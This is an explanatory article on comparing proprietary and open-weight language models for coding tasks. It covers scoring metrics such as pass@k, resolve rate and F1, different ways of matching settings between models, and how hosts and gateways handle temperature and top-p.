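# Comparing proprietary and open-weight language models on software engineering tasks under matched settings

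## What is compared, and the terms used

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training. Programmers use these models to write functions, fix bugs and sort incoming bug reports, and researchers compare them on the same tasks. Many of these tests compare proprietary models, whose owners keep the weights private, with open-weight models, whose weights others can download and run. Fair comparisons are difficult because researchers can inspect and set far more with open-weight models.

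### Proprietary, open-weight and open-source models

Outsiders can use a proprietary model, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only through its owner's service or a host that the owner has licensed. A host is the company or machine that runs a model and answers requests. Programs send text and settings to the host and receive the model's output through an API (application programming interface). DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can host them. One company can release both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, keeps the weights of GPT-5.4 private but has published those of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B.

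Researchers can use an open-weight model without running it on their own machines. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, accessed DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through Google's cloud, much as they accessed Gemini. Cloud access makes it easier to send every model the same request, but researchers give up most of the control they would have if they downloaded the weights.

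"Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. It holds that releasing the weights alone is not enough, since the developer may still withhold the training code, the training data and even a full description of the data. The missing data matters most when comparing models, because a researcher who has only the weights can rerun a model and train it further but cannot look up whether the test questions were in its training set, and in this respect is hardly better off than with a proprietary model.

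Research papers often ignore the distinction between open-weight and open-source models. *SELU* (Peña and Herbold, 2025), a benchmark of 22 tasks on software engineering text, uses "open-source" for all its downloadable models, including Llama 3.2, whose training data Meta has not released. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical test, counting a model as open if everyone with the required hardware can deploy and operate it.

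Some models of both kinds can be fine-tuned, which means training their weights further on examples of the task, but researchers have more control over the process with open models. In the 2025 study *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, researchers fine-tuned Gemini-1.5-Flash through Google's service. They also fine-tuned three small open models, including CodeBERT, on a single graphics card with full access to the training configuration.

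### From prompt to score

One problem in HumanEval is to write a Python function that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The prompt is the text given to the model. For this problem, it contains the start of the function, a one-sentence description and some examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the right answer is 12.

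A chat model is trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers at the start or end of each turn, so software uses a chat template to put the prompt into that layout. The guide *Chat templates* from Hugging Face, a company whose site distributes many open-weight models, shows one short conversation formatted for two models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses the user's words in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role label above each turn. According to the guide, performance would be drastically worse with the wrong markers.

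A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads and writes, and each model family does this differently. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) report that the Llama tokenizer produced sequences 42% longer on average than GPT-4's did for the same text. A limit of 4,000 tokens therefore allows different amounts of code for different models.

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the host's software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling settings such as temperature and top-p control how often the software draws a less likely token. If a request leaves them out, the host applies its defaults. A sample reply in OpenAI's documentation lists both as 1.0. Gupta and colleagues set temperature to 0.2 and top-p to 0.95 for all their models.

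A model stops writing when it produces an end marker, when a stop rule applies or when the reply reaches its token limit. Chen and colleagues needed a stop rule because their model, Codex, would otherwise keep writing more functions. A reply that reaches the limit may break off partway through the code. OpenAI's response format includes a field that gives the reason for an incomplete reply, which researchers can use to tell a cut-off answer from a wrong one.

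A model may surround its code with explanation, so a script has to extract the code before it can be scored. If the script misses a correct answer because of its formatting, the model gets no credit for it. The researcher then runs the extracted function against tests (HumanEval averages 7.7 per problem) in a sandbox that protects the rest of the machine from faulty or malicious code.

Control over these steps is divided as follows.

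| Step | Proprietary model behind an API | Open-weight model on the researcher's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Researcher | Researcher |
| Chat template | Owner, usually out of sight | Model's maker supplies it; researcher can read and replace it |
| Tokenizer | Owner | Model's maker; researcher can inspect it |
| Weights and numerical precision | Owner | Researcher chooses the file and the precision |
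| Sampling settings | Researcher, where the API accepts them; otherwise the host | Researcher; library defaults fill any gaps |
| Token limit | Researcher, up to the host's ceiling | Researcher, up to what the model and hardware allow |
| Extraction and tests | Researcher | Researcher |

When an outside company hosts the open-weight model, that company controls the numerical precision, the default settings and normally the chat template. The researcher can still read the published template, which is stored in the model's tokenizer, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, but has to trust the host to apply it.

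Running a model locally also makes it easier to record exactly which model was used. Baltes and colleagues point out that a researcher can publish the checksum of a downloaded model, so that others can load the identical file. The fingerprint that OpenAI has returned with its replies only lets users detect that something has changed, and nobody outside the company can go back to an earlier version. Local runs are still not perfectly repeatable, because tiny rounding differences on graphics processors can change one token, after which the rest of the output diverges.

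### Four kinds of task

Writing a single function from a description, as in HumanEval, is the oldest and simplest of the common tasks. It requires no knowledge of other code.

Resolving a repository issue is much closer to everyday programming work. In SWE-bench, the model gets a bug report or feature request from a public Python project, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes changed about 33 lines on average. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one of the easier cases, an issue in the mathematics library sympy whose accepted fix changed five lines.

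Few models can read a whole project at once, so the model usually works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. One scaffold, SWE-agent, provides a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search tool and an editor that checks the code for errors. Any score on this task therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the scaffold.

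In vulnerability detection the model usually reads one function and labels it vulnerable or benign. A C function that copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length is vulnerable, because a longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a widely used dataset for this task built from real C and C++ code.

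Classifying issue reports involves text more than code. One SELU task is to decide whether a report concerns a bug, an enhancement or a question. Gupta and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model must decide whether each of 428 reports from JavaScript projects describes a bug in the project's own code, a bug caused by something outside it, or no bug. If an application starts crashing after a library it depends on releases a broken update, the cause is outside the project. But many reports mention a library that had nothing to do with the failure, and a model that relies on the mention alone will misclassify them.

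### Pass@1, pass@k, resolve rate and F1

The usual score for generated functions is pass@1, the probability that one generated solution passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. For the largest Codex model, Chen and colleagues put this probability at 0.17 on the odd-numbers problem above and 0.9 on an easier problem, adding one to every element of a list.

A related score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k solutions passes. To estimate it, a researcher generates n solutions to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that pass, and computes

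pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn from the n are all failures. Take 10 solutions of which 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, simply the share that passed. For k = 2 it gives 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.30)² gives 0.51, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

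Researchers do not always draw the same number of solutions from both kinds of model. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of the open model StarCoder drew 200 per problem from open models and 20 from models behind an API. The smaller sample does not bias pass@1, but it makes the API figures noisier. On a problem that a model solves 30% of the time, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 200 solutions and about 10 with 20.

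For repository issues, the score is the resolve rate, the share of issues for which the patch passes every test in the evaluation. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and must now pass, and others already passed and must keep passing. Models with similar resolve rates can solve quite different sets of issues. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the models the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and the open-weight SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama had resolved.

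Classification needs another measure, because plain accuracy rewards a model for always guessing the commonest label. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, so a program that answers "benign" every time is right 97% of the time and finds nothing. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model catches:

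F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a task has more than two labels, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

F1 still depends heavily on the mix of examples. A detector that catches 80% of vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign ones has an F1 of 0.84 on a test set split evenly between the two. If only 3% of the functions are vulnerable, the same detector scores 0.32, because false alarms outnumber correct detections. The evaluation framework *TREAT* (2025) uses a nearly even sample of 200 PrimeVul functions, so its F1 scores are not comparable with scores on the full dataset. Ding and colleagues argue that a tool with a high F1 may be useless in practice. They prefer to cap the false-alarm rate at a low level, such as 0.5%, and count how many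 vulnerabilities the tool then misses.

### Early comparisons

Proprietary and open models have been compared on HumanEval since its release in 2021, when OpenAI's proprietary Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and the open model GPT-J solved 11.4%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) listed 47.0% for a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, and 69.5% for a fine-tuned version of Meta's open-weight Code Llama, though it also found that papers reported conflicting HumanEval scores. Both kinds of model initially resolved few of the issues in SWE-bench, which come from real projects. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% (roughly 45 issues) and SWE-Llama 0.70% (roughly 16). In mid-2025, Brand and Denain cited 62.3% for Claude 3.7 on a cleaned-up subset of 500 issues, and 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

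### Why people compare them

The most common reason to compare models is to choose a tool. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) considers a practitioner picking a model for a given job, and criticizes earlier work for often leaving out completion time and API costs. The practitioner wants to know how each model would perform in actual use, with the settings and scaffold that suit it. Giving every model identical settings is only one of several possible matching rules, and may be irrelevant to that choice.

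*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) argues that for organisations with strict privacy and audit requirements, the difference between proprietary and locally deployable models matters at least as much as performance. A bank that cannot send its code to an outside company has to use a local model, so it needs to know how much worse that model is than one like Gemini, and whether it is worse at the tasks the bank needs it for.

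*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested how well models check refactorings, which are rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. GPT-5.4 judged 93.8% of 226 cases correctly, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller local model, judged 80.5% correctly. The two did equally well at spotting changed behaviour, each getting 38 of 41 cases right. Most of the gap came from code that would not compile. An ordinary compiler catches such code, so for a team that already runs one, GPT-OSS-20B looks much better than its overall score suggests.

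When cost matters, it may be useful to compare a fine-tuned model with one that has not been fine-tuned. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) tested models on writing test cases, using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. A fine-tuned open-weight Mistral model performed about as well as the GPT-4.1 models did without fine-tuning, at a lower operating cost. When the GPT-4.1 models were also fine-tuned, they again outperformed Mistral. The first result can help a company decide whether to train a small model of its own, but judging which model learns the task best requires comparing them after both have been fine-tuned.

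Many researchers now use language models as instruments, for instance to label thousands of code changes, which gives them a further reason to compare proprietary and open-weight models. De Martino, Castaño and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories*, recommend testing several models for accuracy, interpretability and cost before choosing one. They also repeat others' warning that closed models can change in ways that prevent replication. Other teams can rerun an open-weight model. For this use, whether a study's conclusion holds when one model replaces the other matters more than which model scores higher, so the comparison should cover how often the two agree on individual items as well as their totals.

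## Four meanings of a matched comparison

Researchers who say they tested two models under matched conditions may be using any of four matching rules, which differ in the settings c that each model gets. These settings include everything the researcher chooses apart from the model and the tasks, such as the temperature, prompt, token limit, number of attempts and scaffold. S(M, c) denotes the average score of model M on a fixed set of tasks under settings c, after enough repeats to remove the effect of chance.

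| Matching rule | Scores compared | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings | S(A, c) and S(B, c), with one c for both models | Which model scores higher under these particular conditions? |
| Recommended settings | S(A, r_A) and S(B, r_B), where each r is what the model's maker recommends or, failing that, the default | Which model serves a user better who follows the instructions? |
| Equal budget | S(A, b_A) and S(B, b_B), where both settings use the same number of tokens, calls or dollars | Which model achieves more for the same outlay? |
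| Equal tuning effort | S(A, t_A) and S(B, t_B), where the same search, with the same number of trials, picks each t on separate tasks | Which model is better for a team that will adapt its setup to the model? |

Gupta and colleagues followed the same-settings rule when they ran all their models at a temperature of 0.2. *AIDABench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis tasks, instead uses recommended settings to keep ad hoc choices from distorting the results. It runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0.0, Gemini 3 Pro at 1.0 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 Max at 0.6. Default settings are a weaker basis for comparison than recommended ones, because a default may come from a host or software library that applies the same value to every model.

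Some papers do not follow one rule throughout. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with their recommended sampling settings. It allowed each of them 6,000 reasoning tokens, gave 10,000 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran GPT-5.5 at "medium" effort. The open-weight models' sampling settings follow a clear rule, but the reasoning allowances follow none of the four.

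### What counts as an equal budget

When models are given equal amounts of computation, a smaller model can make more attempts. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Code Llama models, which range from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. One answer from the largest took about as much computation as ten from the smallest. The score was pass@k, with k as large as the computation budget allowed. On HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, the 7- and 13-billion-weight models beat the larger ones at every budget, by up to 15%. This advantage depended on having tests to identify a correct attempt. Without tests, choosing among a small model's attempts worked less well than taking a single answer from a larger model.

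The result can also depend on the unit used to match budgets. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two systems with the same token budget, but one cost $9.77 per million tokens and the other $2.68. It then gave the cheaper system enough extra tokens to match the other's total cost, about $392, and the system with the higher price per token still won. Without this second comparison, a reader could reasonably have attributed the win to higher spending.

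Models given the same upper limit can still use different amounts of time or tokens. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) allowed two hours per task. All nine of its combinations of model and scaffold used less than 15% of that on average, but their token use varied about fivefold. Programs may also apply a limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares systems that build prediction models automatically. Two of them stopped when they reached the time limit, but the paper's own system used the limit only to decide whether to continue its loop, so it could run over. Reporting the time each system actually took is enough to reveal an overrun.

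A limit can also hurt only some models. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 19 open-weight and 7 proprietary models on writing rules that detect cyberattacks. The benchmark allows 70 messages per task and scores a model zero if it runs out, even if it has completed some stages. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and GLM-5.3-flash replaced Kimi-K3 at the top. The leaders were close under both limits, and Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open-weight models match the best proprietary ones. The 70-message result is relevant to a company choosing a model only if the company plans to impose a similar limit.

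### Do identical settings isolate the model?

The usual argument for identical settings goes like this:

1. A score depends only on the model, the settings, the tasks and chance.
2. Both models had the same settings and the same tasks.
3. The researcher repeated the test often enough to rule out chance.
4. Therefore any difference between the scores comes from the models.

The conclusion follows, but it covers only the difference S(A, c) − S(B, c) under the one set of settings, c, that the researcher chose. To conclude that A is better than B at the task in general, one also has to assume that A would still lead under other settings.

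The simplest way for that to hold is if every setting helps or hurts all models equally. The score is then a sum, S(M, c) = q(M) + e(c), where q is the model's quality and e the effect of the settings. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels e(c) and leaves q(A) − q(B), whatever c is. If the effect of a setting depends on the model, the score has a third term, i(M, c), and the difference becomes

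S(A, c) − S(B, c) = q(A) − q(B) + i(A, c) − i(B, c)

The last two terms can outweigh the first two. One choice of c then puts A ahead and another puts B ahead, even though both models use the same settings in each comparison.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) reports such reversals among small open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal.

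Li and Ni made 270 pairwise comparisons across four benchmarks. The same model led under both prompts in 221 of them, the leader changed in 16, and the other 33 were too close to call under at least one prompt. Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16 reversals. On the science questions, its score no longer dropped when the researchers presented the two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, so at least some of the reversals came from its trouble with one prompt format. Coding tasks may be more or less sensitive to settings than multiple-choice questions.

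Temperature also affects models differently. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) tested open models on spotting mistakes in machine-learning code and found no temperature that worked well for all of them. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found different best temperatures even for three versions of Mistral-7B that differed only in their later training.

Giving two models the same numerical settings may not test them under the same conditions. Tokenizers differ, so equal token limits allow slightly different amounts of text, and some APIs don't let users set the temperature at all.

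There is still a good case for identical settings. They take one line to describe, and another team can apply them to a model released after the original test. They also leave the researcher little room to favour a model. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) examined how far a researcher's choice of prompts could change the ranking of six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. They tested the models with about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks. By giving one model its best prompts and the rest their worst, they could rank any of the six first, including the one that normally came last.

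A researcher who fixes one prompt for all the models before the test cannot adjust it later to favor one of them. The initial choice of prompt can still favor a model, though. If the researcher refined the prompt while reading GPT's answers, it is already tuned to GPT. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing all the models under two or three common settings and reporting each result separately, as Li and Ni recommend for prompts with and without examples.

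### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Model P is proprietary and Model W is open-weight. Both write short functions, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved, measured on enough tasks that chance doesn't affect it. One attempt by P uses 1,000 output tokens and costs 4 cents. One attempt by W uses 2,000 tokens, because it reasons for longer, but costs only 1 cent. When a model gets several attempts, unit tests identify a correct one if there is one.

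| Rule | Conditions | P | W | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings | Temperature 0.2, shared prompt, one attempt | 60 | 54 | P |
| Recommended settings | P at temperature 1.0, W at 0.6, shared prompt, one attempt | 61 | 63 | W |
| Equal money | 4 cents per task: one attempt for P, four for W | 61 | 76 | W |
| Equal tokens | 2,000 tokens per task: two attempts for P, one for W | 70 | 63 | P |
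| Equal tuning effort | 20 combinations of prompt and temperature tried for each on separate tasks, one attempt | 72 | 67 | P |

The two equal-budget rows use the recommended settings. W does badly at temperature 0.2, so it falls behind P under the same-settings rule. P gains more from a better prompt, so it leads again after tuning. All the rows are correct. A company that has unit tests and pays by the token should choose W, based on the equal-money row. A company that has no tests and is willing to spend a week on prompts should choose P. A paper that reported only one row as the "matched" comparison would mislead one of these companies.

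### Tuning every model equally

To apply the equal-tuning rule, the researcher sets aside some tasks and uses them to try the same number of candidate settings for each model. The researcher then scores each model's best setting once on the remaining tasks, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true pass rate of 50%, and a researcher tries each on 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, so reporting that score would overstate the pass rate by about nine points.

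*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) applied the same prompt-search methods to four proprietary and two open-weight models, and kept the test questions out of the search. None of its seven benchmarks involved coding. The open-weight Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points on average, while OpenAI's o3 Mini gained only 2.3. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but the models' order by average score stayed the same, and the gap between first and last shrank from 23 points to 13. The gains are slightly inflated because Aali and colleagues picked the best prompting method for each model by its test score. Most of the average gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the more elaborate searches added almost nothing. A researcher with little time could therefore get much of the benefit from a better shared prompt.

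Tuning the prompt can also change which kind of model scores higher. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) compared three proprietary and two open-weight models, all unnamed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a proprietary model came first with 85.0% when the models shared a prompt, and an open-weight model with 8 billion weights scored 81.3%. After tuning, the small model led with 93.0% to 89.7%. Its gain probably came mostly from how it presented its answers, rather than from better arithmetic. In one example from before tuning, it worked out the right answer, 91 trees, but ended its response with "after 10 years", so the scoring script, which took the last number, read the answer as 10. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the answer at the end.

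Whether such a gain should count depends on the purpose of the test. A company that can write its own prompt will benefit from it, whereas a researcher studying mathematical ability would do better to keep the prompt fixed. The same paper also shows how easily tuning and scoring examples can overlap. Its database-query test had only 56 examples, and the paper tuned on most of them before scoring on all of them, so one open-weight model's ten-point gain on that test is not reliable.

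Prompt tuning can also change the ranking of more recent models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite initially scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark on chess puzzles, but overtook both once each model had a tuned prompt.

Bias arises when authors tune only their own model or method. *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports choosing the settings for its new method on 100 training questions, separately for each model family, and running the competing methods with their published settings. That may be nearly fair to a competitor whose settings came from a similar search, but less so to one whose settings came from other models or tasks. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's test of embedding models, a model rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompts and the others kept their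 defaults. They point out that this can happen without intent to cheat, when developers report the prompt that worked best for them.

Unequal effort can bias a comparison of proprietary and open-weight models in either direction. A team that has fine-tuned an open-weight model may have spent weeks on it and only an afternoon on the GPT baseline. Another team may have developed its prompts on GPT over several months and then tried an open-weight model once. Counting trials is the easiest way to check for equal effort, as long as the count includes informal attempts made before the official search began.

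### Two studies from 2026

In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) asked ten models to write code for 24 everyday jobs, such as refunding an order. They crashed each program just before each of its writes and emails, then ran it again. They called code unsafe if a crash could leave the data half-updated, for example with the customer credited but the order still marked as paid. On some tasks, they also called it unsafe if the job failed or was repeated after the restart. Of the code that worked when it wasn't crashed, 50% was unsafe for the six models they ran themselves and 26% for the four they used through an API.

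Two of the four API models, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, are open-weight, so the API models' lead over the local models does not show that proprietary models beat open-weight ones. When the researchers asked all ten models to repair unsafe code, Gemma 4 succeeded 99% of the time after two rounds and Claude Sonnet 5 98%. The best local model managed 61%. The local models are also mostly smaller and older, specialize in code and do not reason before answering, and three of them ran at reduced numerical precision. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and Mahmud and colleagues do not claim to know which does.

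The researchers tested some of the differences one at a time. All ten models first ran at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, although the researchers could not verify that the hosts of the reasoning models applied those values. The local models then ran again at their own recommended settings. Their unsafe share stayed at 50%, and the gap to the API models was still 24 points. Switching off Gemma 4's reasoning shifted its result by 5 points, and changing the precision of one local model shifted its result by 1 to 3 points. So the choice between common and recommended sampling does not explain the gap, and reasoning and precision probably explain little of it, which leaves size, age and training as possible explanations.

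The group average varied less than the scores of individual models. On a subset of six tasks, individual local models' scores changed by up to 19 points in the reruns. At lower temperatures, two of the three local models tested no longer benefited from an explicit request for crash safety. Ranking individual local models would therefore require much more care over settings than comparing the groups.

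The paper's main finding does not depend on a matching rule. Python's database library normally groups writes so that a crash cancels all of them, but a programmer can switch this off. Mahmud and colleagues tested the same programs with grouping on and off. Of the database code that survived every crash with grouping on, 54% failed with it off. Each program was compared with itself, so differences between the models could not have produced the result.

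The February 2026 benchmark *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks* is harder to interpret. It ranks 11 models on five tasks. Three involve code, and the other two involve writing a blog post and a research report. The paper acknowledges that temperature and other settings were not controlled, so the comparison follows none of the four rules. Each model attempted each task once for 0, 1 or 2 points, and totals ranged from 8 to 10 out of a possible 10.

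All the models succeeded at all three coding tasks, and some of the differences in their scores have little to do with software. For example, three models left the keyword "K8s" out of the blog post. Kimi-K2.5 came last with 8 points because it failed the research task, where the agent program garbled its web search requests. It must have received full marks on the other four tasks to reach 8, and a working search tool could have put it level with the leaders.

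The benchmark ranks models with equal scores by speed, which depends partly on the host. The paper also says that models with perfect scores differed 22-fold in completion time, but in its results table the two models behind that figure each scored 9. The four models with perfect scores differed about eightfold, from 44 to 355 seconds. The benchmark is decent evidence that all 11 models could do these three coding jobs at least once with this agent program, but its ranking is not a sound basis for choosing among them.

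## Temperature and other sampling settings

To match settings, a researcher has to give every model the same temperature and top-p. Many current proprietary models reject these settings, and a few accept but ignore them. A paper may therefore report one temperature for all its models when only some ran at it.

### How the settings work

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, known as a logit. The host's software turns the scores into probabilities:

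p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely by widening the gaps between the scores, while a temperature above 1 narrows those gaps. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token.

Top-k and top-p shorten the list of candidate tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the fewest tokens, starting from the most probable, whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1.

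Suppose a model has written `for i in range(` and only four tokens could come next: "len", "0", "1" and "n", with invented scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19, so "len" has a probability of 20.09/31.19, or 64.4%. With top-p at 0.95, the first two tokens have a combined probability of only 88.1%, so the software also keeps the third and drops "n".

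| Settings | len | 0 | 1 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Temperature 1, top-k 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

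The last row uses the settings that Gupta and colleagues chose for classifying issue reports. The temperature is above zero, but top-p removes every token except "len", so the model always chooses "len" at this step. An older answer on Microsoft's support forum, *Recommended openai temperature and top_p*, advises changing temperature or top-p but not both. The table's figures are for software that applies temperature before top-p. If the software applied top-p first, a top-p of 0.95 would keep three tokens in this example at any temperature.

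Small differences at one step add up over a whole function. If a function involved 20 choices like this one, sampling at temperature 0.2 without a cut would produce the most likely token all 20 times in 87% of attempts, compared with about one attempt in 6,700 at temperature 1. The lower temperature isn't necessarily better, because a loop that starts with "0" can be just as correct as one that starts with "len", and a researcher who gives a model ten attempts at a task gains little if all ten are nearly identical.

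### Configured, sent and applied values

A reported temperature of 0 could refer to any of three values. The configured value is set in the researcher's script, the sent value is in the request that reaches the host, and the applied value is the one the host uses to draw tokens. These values can differ because software can change the temperature before the request reaches the host or after it arrives.

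Client programs sometimes change the temperature before sending a request. Polymech documents a client that replaces the user's temperature with 1.0 for reasoning models and leaves it alone for standard ones. A researcher who set 0.2 for both kinds would therefore send 1.0 to the reasoning models and 0.2 to the standard ones. Other clients send settings that the user never chose. On the website of Drupal, a system for building websites, user siva01 reported that an AI assistant failed with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 because it sent a top-p value that the service rejected.

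A gateway can also hide the fact that a model ignores the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage in the question. Every request set the temperature to zero and went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to the companies hosting each model. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the temperature setting, and according to Akimitsu, OpenAI's own API returns an error if a request includes it. On 17 June 2026, Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5 and got a normal short answer with no error or warning. Akimitsu concludes that OpenAI's reasoning models ran at their internal default throughout the study, rather than at zero.

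The study's main result, that the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, doesn't depend on all the models having the same temperature, because it compares each model with itself. But Akimitsu also found that reasoning models switched between answers when they were wrong, while models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Some of the reasoning models sampled at their default temperature and the others ran at zero, which could account for part of that difference.

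An open-weight model can have the same problem when someone else hosts it. Akimitsu quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which says that setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". Akimitsu sees confirmation in two identical requests to DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, which produced different derivations. This is weak evidence, because the output of hosted models often varies even when the temperature really is zero. DeepSeek's documentation also covers only DeepSeek's own service. In the main study, requests to R1 went through OpenRouter to a different company, Novita, which may have applied the temperature. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it can set the temperature directly.

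The same model can handle temperature settings differently depending on the route used to reach it, even within one reseller. APIYI, which resells access to GPT-6 Astra, tested its own routes to the model in September 2026. The routes through OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure returned an error when a request included a temperature. A third, unofficial route accepted the setting but ignored it. The error is more useful to a researcher because it shows that the planned comparison is impossible.

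### What current models accept

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) provides the broadest count of these restrictions. Dai and Fan tested how far 205 models could count identical items and wanted to run every model at temperature zero. In their catalogue, first published in May 2026 and since revised, 33 models offer no temperature control. All 33 are proprietary, with 27 from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google. A further 25 models accept no seed, the number that lets a user repeat the same random draws. Dai and Fan kept the restricted models because dropping them would have removed OpenAI's whole reasoning line, and they marked each one in the data so that others could exclude it.

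The rules for sampling settings can differ between models from the same company, and they often depend on whether the model is reasoning. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from requests to any GPT-6 model unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that level, so their users cannot set a temperature.

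Users have worked out some of the rules for older models by testing them. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, includes a table of tested combinations in which GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p at reasoning effort "none". Dai and Fan list GPT-5.2 as rejecting temperature, but they and the table can both be right if Dai and Fan had reasoning switched on. In another discussion, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users report that GPT-5 mini and nano accept no temperature other than 1.

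Google's models have generally accepted more sampling settings. A sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature, top-p, top-k and a seed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dai and Fan found that the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts a temperature, but the setting has no effect.

| Model | What happens to a custom temperature | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Not supported | OpenAI, September 2026 |
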